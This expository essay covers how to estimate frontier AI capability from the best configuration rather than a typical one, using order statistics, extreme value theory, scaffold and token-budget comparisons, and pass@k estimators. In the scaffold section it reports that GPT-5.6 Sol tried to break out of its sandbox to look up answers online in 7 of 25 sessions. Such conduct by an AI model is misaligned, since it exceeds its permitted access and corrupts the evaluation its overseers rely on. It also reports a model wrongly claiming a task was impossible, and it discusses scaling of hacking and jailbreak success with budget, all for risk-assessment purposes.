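# Estimating frontier AI capability from the best performer rather than the typical deployment

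## What is the best performer, and how does the maximum of many draws behave?

Capability evaluation means giving an AI model a set of tasks and scoring its answers to find out what the model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent testers use the results to compare models, and sometimes to decide whether a model is safe to release. But the same model scores differently if the tester rewords the instructions, connects a code interpreter, or pays for an hour of computing time instead of a minute.

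Most published scores describe one ordinary setup, which is roughly what a company choosing a customer-service model needs to know. But someone who wants help breaking into a computer network can try many prompts, buy more computing time and keep only the attempt that works, so a tester assessing that risk has to estimate the upper end of the model's range of performance. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, accordingly suggests using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

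### Configurations, and what "best" ranges over

A configuration is a model together with the prompt, scaffold, tools, sampling settings and budget it is tested with. The prompt is the written instructions. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a way to act over many steps. Sampling settings control how random each answer is, and the budget limits how much text the model may read and write, usually measured in tokens (word fragments). Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

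A maximum can range over any of these parts, starting with the single sample. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one configuration can fail a task nine times and solve it on the tenth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* as an elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour in one sampled output. For many prompts, this probability was below 1% but above zero. For pass-or-fail tasks, evaluators call the maximum over k samples pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

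Prompts are the next level. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested *ESPO*, their automatic prompt-rewriting method, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 23.2% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with a deliberately bad prompt and 94.5% with the prompt that ESPO found.

Scaffolds matter too, and the "best" result across them can mean two things. *ReCreate* (2026) tested one model on a set of software issues under several human-designed scaffolds. The best single scaffold solved 147 issues, and together the scaffolds solved 184. The first figure is the maximum of the totals, which anyone can reach by using that scaffold for every issue. The second is the maximum taken issue by issue, which is never smaller than the maximum of the totals. Reaching it requires knowing which scaffold to use for each issue, or running them all and recognising the working fix.

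Budgets are a little different because they can be ranked by size. A larger budget is usually better, although longer runs sometimes hurt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on their five main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They also distinguished between using the tokens on one long attempt and spreading them over several short ones, since the two can give different scores for the same number of tokens. They describe their results as a lower bound because they used simple general methods and did not tune a scaffold to each benchmark. The last level is the model itself, where the maximum is taken over all the models the developers have released, or all those they have built.

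### Three different numbers

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts and the best score observed is 51%. Another evaluator with 20 other prompts might get 47% or 54%, and the average over all such repetitions is the expected best of 20 draws. This average depends on the population of prompts and the number drawn. The best score that any configuration could reach depends on the model and the space of possible setups, not on which or how many prompts an evaluator tries, and nobody observes it directly.

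People easily confuse the three. A statement like "We tried 1,000 prompts and the top score was 56%" reports the first number, supports an estimate of the second, and gives at most a lower bound on the third. On a short test it may not give a lower bound, because luck raises the highest of many noisy scores (the winner's curse). Biau (2026) proves in *The Random Analyst* that scoring the chosen candidate on fresh data removes this bias when every candidate has the same true value. The International Network tells testers to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another.

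### The distribution of a maximum

Let F(x) be the share of some large population of prompts that scores x or less, and let an evaluator draw n prompts from it independently. The best of the n scores x or less only if every one of them does. Independence means that the probabilities multiply:

P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)ⁿ

The formula holds for any F. Solving F(x)ⁿ = 1/2 gives the median of the best of n draws. For 100 draws, that median is the score that only 0.7% of the population exceeds.

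The expected value takes more work. For a standard normal distribution, with Φ for its cumulative distribution and φ for its density, it is

E(best of n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

This is the integral for the largest value in the sample. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general version, which covers every order statistic (a value defined by its rank, such as the largest or the second largest). The integral has no general closed form, and the essayist Gwern, who compared several ways of computing it, recommends numerical integration and a lookup table. For quick work, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a good approximation: the largest of n standard normal draws lies on average about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean.

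Now take prompts whose true scores are roughly normal, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Prompts tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score | Standard deviation of the best | Chance that the best exceeds 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 5.0 points | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 48% | 2.9 points | 1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 53% | 2.1 points | 13% |
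| 1,000 | 3.24 | 56% | 1.8 points | 74% |

The first ten prompts raise the expected best score by about 8 points, the next 90 by 5, and the next 900 by less than 4. A million prompts would bring it to about 64%. For large n, the gain grows like √(2 ln n) standard deviations, but this rule overestimates the gain at realistic values of n. In Biau's example with 2,981 independent candidates, it gives 4.00, while the exact value is 3.54.

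A common shortcut replaces the expected best of n draws with the score that a share 1/n of the population exceeds. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of n queries this way. The two numbers are close but not equal. All n draws fall below that score with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for large n, so the best of n beats it about 63% of the time. With 100 prompts in the example, the shortcut gives 51.6% and the expected best is 52.5%. The difference matters more for small n. Liu and colleagues use the same shortcut in the theory behind ESPO, where four strategies each propose a prompt. They get a gain of 0.67 standard deviations from the search, while the expected best of four independent normal draws is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean.

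### Correlated draws

The table assumes that prompts are independent, but real prompts seldom are. An evaluator might write a hundred prompts by wording each of ten ideas in ten nearly identical ways. If all the wordings of an idea score about the same, the evaluator effectively has ten draws and should expect a best score of 48%, rather than the 53% in the table's row for 100.

Biau works out the case in which every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ. Each candidate's deviation from the mean is then the sum of a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every candidate equally, so picking the highest gains only from the individual parts, and the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the gain falls from 2.51 standard deviations to 1.77, about what 16 independent prompts would give. With ρ = 0.9, it falls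 to 0.79, less than three independent prompts would give.

Another of Biau's examples fits prompt-writing rather well. Suppose a prompt consists of ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a worked example or ask for a plan first, and the choices have independent, additive effects of similar size. There are 1,024 possible prompts, but those that differ in one choice score nearly alike, so the expected best of all 1,024 is only 2.52 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as for 100 independent prompts.

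The effective number of draws depends on what it is used for. For the precision of an average, the Kish effective sample size from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), reduces 100 draws with ρ = 0.5 to about 2. For the maximum, the same 100 draws are equivalent to 16 independent draws, as shown above.

*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of programs that search for strategies automatically, deliberately uses the raw count of strategies tried to set the score that a strategy must beat to rule out luck. Overcounting raises the required score, and a program could otherwise lower it by flooding the search with near-copies. In tests for a dangerous capability, the same overcount errs in the unsafe direction, because a thousand failed prompts can look like a thorough search even if they are all variations on a few ideas.

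### The three limit types

Assuming a normal distribution matters little for the expected best of ten prompts but a lot for the expected best of 1,000. If scores were instead spread evenly between 31.3% and 48.7%, the mean would still be 40% and the standard deviation 5 points. The expected best of ten would be 47.1%, compared with 47.7% for the normal population, and the expected best of 1,000 would be 48.6%, compared with 56.2%. An evaluator who has seen ten scores can hardly tell which population they came from.

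Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and far tails, restricts how the maximum of many draws can behave. Its best-known result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. It concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, rescaled by subtracting one suitable number and dividing by another, both of which may change with n. If the rescaled maximum settles into a fixed, non-trivial distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families, apart from shifting and stretching, but the theorem does not guarantee that it settles.

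*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the theorem to best-of-n selection, in which a system produces n answers and submits the one that a scorer ranks highest. Light-tailed distributions such as the normal lead to the Gumbel type, and the maximum of normal draws keeps rising as n grows, but ever more slowly. Heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto lead to the Fréchet type, where a larger sample can produce a maximum far above the previous one. The beta distribution has a hard upper limit and leads to the Weibull type, where the maximum approaches that limit. The formula exp{−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)} covers all three types. Its shape parameter γ is negative for Weibull, zero for Gumbel (as a limiting case) and positive for Fréchet.

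Scores capped at 100% rule out the Fréchet type, which needs a tail with no upper limit. Weibull is the natural choice, but Gumbel remains possible because some distributions thin out so quickly below their upper limit that their maxima behave like those of distributions without one. The true upper limit may also be below 100%, and the evaluator does not know it in advance. For example, if no prompt can get a model to solve 40 of the 100 tasks in a test, the limit is at most 60%.

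The normal curve can still be used for scores well below the limit, but it breaks down near it. With a mean of 85% and the same spread, the table's method gives an impossible expected best of 101% for 1,000 prompts. One way to avoid this is to change the scale, as Jones and colleagues do. They convert each elicitation probability p to −log(−log p), which has no upper limit, and assume that the converted values have a Gumbel tail. Yano and colleagues caution that even where the Gumbel type is right, normal maxima approach it slowly, so at ten or a hundred draws the exact F(x)ⁿ is better if F is well estimated.

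Working with maxima also discards data, since 1,000 prompts in blocks of 100 yield only ten maxima. *Pareto processes for threshold exceedances in spatial extremes* (2024) explains the alternative, the peaks-over-threshold method, which uses every observation above a high fixed threshold u. Above such a threshold, most familiar distributions resemble a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale σ and the same γ as before. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the resulting estimate of a far quantile (the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies). If a share s of prompts scores above u, then the score that only a smaller share q exceeds is about u + (σ/γ)[(s/q)^γ − 1]. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts score above 48%, σ is 2 points, and the evaluator wants the score that only one prompt in 10,000 exceeds.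 With γ = −0.2 the estimate is 55%, and no prompt can score above 58%. With γ = 0 the estimate is 60%, and the distribution has no upper limit. Fifty observations fix γ only to within about 0.1 either way (one standard error), so they barely separate these two cases. A lower threshold would add data, but it would include scores from the body of the distribution, where the approximation is worse.

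### Two assumptions that AI evaluation strains

All these results concern random draws from one fixed population, but engineers don't draw prompts at random. They write one, read the failures and rewrite it, as the International Network recommends. ESPO automates this process. It uses a language model to sort all the errors on the training tasks into three to seven patterns, applies four strategies to generate new prompts in response, and then merges and refines the best prompts in two further rounds. ESPO builds later prompts from earlier ones, so the independence assumed in Liu and colleagues' theoretical bound does not describe their own algorithm very well.

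A designed search can find prompts that score far higher than the spread of the first few would suggest, but it can also get stuck on variations of one bad idea. On the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, the open model Qwen3 32B scored 15% with a weak starting prompt. ESPO raised this to 91.4%. GEPA, a rival method that rewrites prompts in an evolutionary loop, started from the same prompt and finished 56 points below ESPO. The number of candidates is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and it is the only feature of a search that F(x)ⁿ takes into account.

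The population also changes, because new scaffolds and cheaper tokens add configurations that did not exist when the evaluator estimated F. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a trial release can partly correct a mismatch but cannot account for shifts over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so testing at a budget that was adequate for last year's models can understate the capability of this year's. Even small shifts matter. If the mean in the worked example rises from 40% to 45% and the spread stays the same, the expected best of ten prompts becomes 52.7%, slightly higher than the expected best of a hundred prompts before the shift.

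## How far do typical scores fall below the strongest known configuration?

In the worked example, the best of a thousand prompts scored about 16 points above the average prompt. Changing the scaffold can affect a score much more. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports both figures in *ARC Prize 2026*, along with a larger gap for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

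### Scaffolds and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal as they play. People can solve every game, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took. A model that can't remember what it has learned will do badly.

The standard scaffold limits what a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and its own brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and with compaction, which replaces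 old history with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways on a separate, semi-private set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter, which keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The adapter result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

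The gap depends on how much the model reasons before it acts. With the standard scaffold, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning switched off. Switching from the standard scaffold to the adapter therefore raises the score by about 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort.

Outside developers found similar gains for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.2%. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the developer Jeremy Berman ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. Berman wrote no elaborate prompt and no code specific to the test. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the 25 public games, for a total of $540. It wrote 269 programs as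 it played, including a parser for every game and working simulators for nine of them. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% for the same model inside its own agent system, and Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, reports 99.95%. Both have software to promote, but the model scored above 96% in three separately built scaffolds, so a fluke is unlikely.

The comparison with the official 30.2% is a little unfair because the public games seem easier. With the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard. If the public games raised Opus 5's score in the same proportion, its baseline would be about 51%, still far below 96%.

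Berman also ran the same setup with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and got 73.7%. So OpenAI's recommended settings brought out at most about half of what the model could do on these games. However, 凤凰网 reports that Sol tried to get out of its sandbox and look for answers online in 7 of the 25 sessions. The sandbox had no internet connection, but giving a model more tools also gives it more ways to cheat.

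A scaffold can also affect how long a model keeps trying. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) compares two ways of condensing a long history, using a DeepSeek model on long tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities. With one, the model repeatedly tried to stop early, and in most runs it wrote in at least one of its summaries that the task was impossible. With the other, it was still making progress late in the run and finished with a higher average score at a lower cost.

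### Prompts and settings

ESPO's 71-point gain on MMLU started from a deliberately bad prompt. Starting there is a fair way to test a method for repairing prompts, but the gain greatly overstates how much performance an ordinary user is missing, because a weak baseline can account for most of a gap.

In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and raised the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) attributes the gain to the repair of an accidentally bad configuration. The unedited model had been tested in its long-form thinking mode, where it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems. With that mode off, which is the default, the unedited model scores between 44% and 52%, so users could have avoided the problem by keeping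 the default. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

OpenAI makes a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-3. ChatGPT and Codex both keep the model's reasoning and use compaction, so the benchmark's standard scaffold is weaker than the setup people use every day with OpenAI's models. A "typical" test score can therefore understate a model's performance in ordinary use as well as its best performance.

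### Token budgets

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports experiments with the security company Irregular on how larger budgets affect success on hacking tasks. Both ran older and newer models, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

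Larger token budgets raise scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack, *The Last Ones*, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

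AISI summarises this with a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimates that frontier models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend and solved the longest tasks nearly every time with only 2.5 million tokens. The suite is too easy to show what a larger budget would add for models like these.

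Outside hacking, the results vary. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget in common use on each of five benchmarks with a larger budget of their own, averaging over six models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Largest typical budget | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
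| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because typical token budgets are already large. Testers allow up to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, though some published tests stop at less than a million. AISI reports an increase of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the starting budget is 1 million tokens instead. HealthBench scores barely improve above the typical budget, even though that budget is tiny. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

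Feedback has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt and gave credit if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the software showed whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. Someone breaking into a computer gets this feedback automatically, because the attack either works or fails, but a patient asking about a rash usually doesn't.

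Irregular proposes cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, as a guide to the economics of an attack. It is high at small budgets, where hardly any attempt succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, where the extra money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. A thrifty attacker would choose the budget per attempt that minimizes cost per success. Capability does not peak at that budget, because an attacker with more money can spend more per attempt and still gain some successes.

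### Further training

A developer can also change the model itself. In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) compared the effect of further training with that of changing the scaffold. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, such as fixing a server or building a simple website, with 500,000 tokens per task. With the same basic scaffold, the raw model solved 5% and OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30%. METR puts the gain from OpenAI's further training at 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's most elaborate agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

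METR then tried to improve on the June version. It adjusted the prompts and added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase a model's capability dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent.

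The gain was not statistically significant, but it may not have been small. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the data are compatible with anything from no gain to about 16 points. The 26-point gap is also uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting might have narrowed the gap. It also chose tasks that it expected to separate these agents, which may have inflated the differences. But METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, and someone with the weights could do more.

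The conclusion fits newer models less well. METR's agents stopped improving before they reached 500,000 tokens, and AISI says that extra budget rarely changed results on hacking tasks until late 2025. Better tools and more time do little for a model that loses track after a few dozen steps. But a code interpreter and a complete log help a lot when a model can write its own parser for an unfamiliar game, as Opus 5 could.

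### Older models in academic papers

All these gaps compare configurations of one model, apart from the changes that training made to GPT-4. Academic papers often also test a model that is already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 met their inclusion criteria. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150.

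The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. But only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of testing, so most dates in the audit are estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers careful enough to report the date may also use newer models, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap. The models were behind either way, but the 10.45-point figure is much less certain than one would expect from the sample size.

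The papers also leave out details of the configuration. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% stated in the full text whether reasoning was on or off, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be unable to tell that the researchers tested a small model with reasoning off and no web search.

Gringras and Salahshoor also show how several weaknesses could compound. If nine parts of a configuration each independently retain 95% of the best performance, the whole retains 63% (0.95⁹). At 90% each, it retains 39%. Their own example, based partly on published scores, ends at 12%, but this is only an illustration. Four of its factors compare different models as well as different setups, and a strong scaffold can partly make up for a weak prompt. The audit also didn't rerun any experiments, so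 it can't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a stronger model.

### Which score to use

Serious users choose a setup that suits their task. For example, a company that wants a model to fix software will connect it to the code and let it run tests, so a score measured without those tools underestimates what the company will get.

An attacker can raise a model's success rate just by giving it a larger token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it above a threshold for dangerous capability. A run with the larger budget costs around $10, which almost anyone could afford.

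Setups also improve while a model's weights stay the same. In August 2026, Berman and NVIDIA each published a configuration that more than tripled Opus 5's official score. METR's example protocol adds a safety margin to test results to account for such improvements, and names stolen weights as a particular concern.

The typical score is also useful, because someone who relies on a model every day needs to know how often it fails in ordinary use, and the best configuration's score is little guide to that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative, in the same month that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Both observations can be right, because expert users can set up a task so that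 the model's weakness hardly matters, and most people don't.

A standard setup also makes comparisons fair. When OpenAI published its higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores for this reason, The Decoder reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later criticised OpenAI for building the GPT-6 Astra launch around the 99.9% score. Part of the gap between that score and GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% comes from the scaffold rather than the new model. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels, which seems the right solution because a buyer comparing providers and a tester looking for the upper end need different numbers.

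The objection about tuning to the benchmark is harder to settle. Particle News reported that a scaffold built at Duke University raised a Claude model's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game from 0.25% to 97.1%. If its builders designed it around that game, part of the score measures their understanding of the puzzle. Running the scaffold on games they had never seen would show how much. Tuning explains the later gains less well, because Berman's setup contained nothing specific to the games, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private set with two features that OpenAI already uses in its ordinary products.

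## What does one model gain from repeated attempts?

A user can also keep the same configuration and try again. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures how much this helps.

### A single task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

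pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% success rate reaches 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred.

Independence means every attempt starts from scratch. As Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), this excludes methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after reading the error message, or rewording a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) after each refusal. Those methods can do better, so pass@k is not an upper limit on what someone can achieve with k attempts.

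### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

Evaluators don't know p, so they record n attempts and count the c successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that substituting c/n for p in the pass@k formula gives a biased estimate. The failure rate (1 − p)ᵏ curves upward, so underestimating p raises it by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. This makes the pass@k estimate too low on average. If the true success rate is 20%, pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%, but estimates from ten attempts average only 59.4%.

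Their own estimator counts groups of attempts. Ten attempts contain 252 different groups of five, and each group is a fair sample of what five attempts can do. In 56 of the groups, all five attempts come from the eight failures. The other 196 include at least one success, so the estimate is 196/252, or 78%. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the general formula is

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

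Any group of k attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction of all groups that fail completely therefore has this expected value, even though the groups overlap, so the estimator is unbiased. For 2 successes in 10, the obvious calculation is closer if the true rate is exactly 20%. But another ten attempts at the same task might include one success, or four, and only the unbiased estimator averages 67.2% over all possible outcomes. The score for a whole benchmark is the mean of these estimates over its tasks.

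An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. When k equals n, the recorded attempts form only one group, so the estimate for each task is either 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. A task with no recorded success gets an estimate of zero for every k, but the true probability may not be zero (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026). For example, a model with a 5% success rate fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time. The estimator also works only for k up to n, and forecasting beyond that requires assumptions about the tasks.

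### Why a benchmark average rises slowly

Take five benchmarks on which a model solves half the tasks on average in one attempt:

| Success rates across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 90% on the rest | 50% | 82.6% | 99.999% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| Piled up near 0 and 100% (a beta distribution with both parameters ½) | 50% | 82.4% | 94.4% |
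| 0% on half the tasks, 100% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first row applies the single-task formula to the benchmark's average success rate. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and extra attempts add little on the easy ones. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Pass@10 is therefore 10/11.

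What happens at large k depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. Suppose the density of success rates near zero is c·p^(α−1), where c and α are positive constants (c no longer counts successes). For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation that substitutes z = kp:

average failure rate ≈ ∫ c·p^(α−1)·e^(−kp) dp = c·k^(−α) ∫ z^(α−1)·e^(−z) dz = c·Γ(α)·k^(−α)

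Here Γ is the gamma function, so c·Γ(α) is a constant and the overall failure rate falls as a power of k. On any single task, failure falls exponentially, which is much faster. The overall failure rate falls more slowly because most tasks with success rates well below 1/k are still unsolved after k attempts, and the share of such tasks shrinks only as k^(−α).

The evenly spread benchmark has α = 1, so doubling the attempts halves the failure rate. In the fourth row α is ½, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues say that values below 1 are common. They measured 0.34 for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems, which means that halving the failure rate takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

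Failure falls faster when no task has a success rate near zero. If every task has a success rate of at least 10%, the failure rate after k attempts can't exceed 0.9ᵏ, which falls exponentially. The second and fourth rows are almost the same at ten attempts, but at a hundred the second has 0.001% of its tasks unsolved and the fourth has 5.6%. A benchmark with a finite number of tasks can't follow a power law forever. Once k is large enough for the hardest solvable task, the failure rate either falls exponentially or levels off at the share of tasks the model never solves.

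The hard tasks also affect how to divide a limited number of attempts. A task takes 1/p attempts on average, and when α is 1 or less, the average of 1/p over all tasks is infinite. Someone who finishes each task before starting the next can get stuck on one and never reach the others. Meir and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to give every unsolved task one attempt per round. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, this took 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than finishing the issues one by one. An attacker who can choose among thousands of targets benefits in the same way, because they find the easy targets early and can ignore the rest.

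### From 100 attempts to 10,000

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used their estimator on Codex, an early programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. They also found that more random sampling works better when the model gets more attempts, because only one has to succeed. For one smaller version of the model, the best temperature (the setting that controls randomness) was 0.2 for one attempt (pass@1) and 0.8 for 100 attempts (pass@100). An evaluator who keeps the single-attempt temperature for 100 attempts will therefore underestimate pass@100.

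Three years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per task in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, 250 attempts raised a DeepSeek model from 15.9% to 56%, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost. Repetition didn't help eight models from the Pythia family, which solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

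Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves for coverage (another name for pass@k) were fitted well by log(coverage) ≈ a·kᵇ, with a and b both negative. The fit was poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing formal proofs. Near full coverage, −log(coverage) almost equals the failure rate, so the formula becomes the power law derived above.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained why average failure follows a power law as attempts increase in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They reanalysed Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Failure on each problem or request fell exponentially, and only the average across them followed a power law. They proved that this happens if the distribution of single-attempt success rates has a power-law density near zero and, under mild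 conditions, only if it does. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception in the jailbreak data, where its average failure fell faster than any power law. Every request had worked on it at least once within the sampling budget, so it lacked the very hard cases that slow the average's decline.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts every correct answer, including lucky guesses. On questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% with one attempt and 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, with ten. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest. It scores 62.5% at pass@1 and 97% at pass@10. Ten attempts shrink its lead over random guessing from 37.5 points to less than 3, so pass@k at high k on a multiple-choice test is very weak evidence of what a model knows. Real models don't guess quite this randomly, and one that picks the same wrong option every time gains nothing from repetition.

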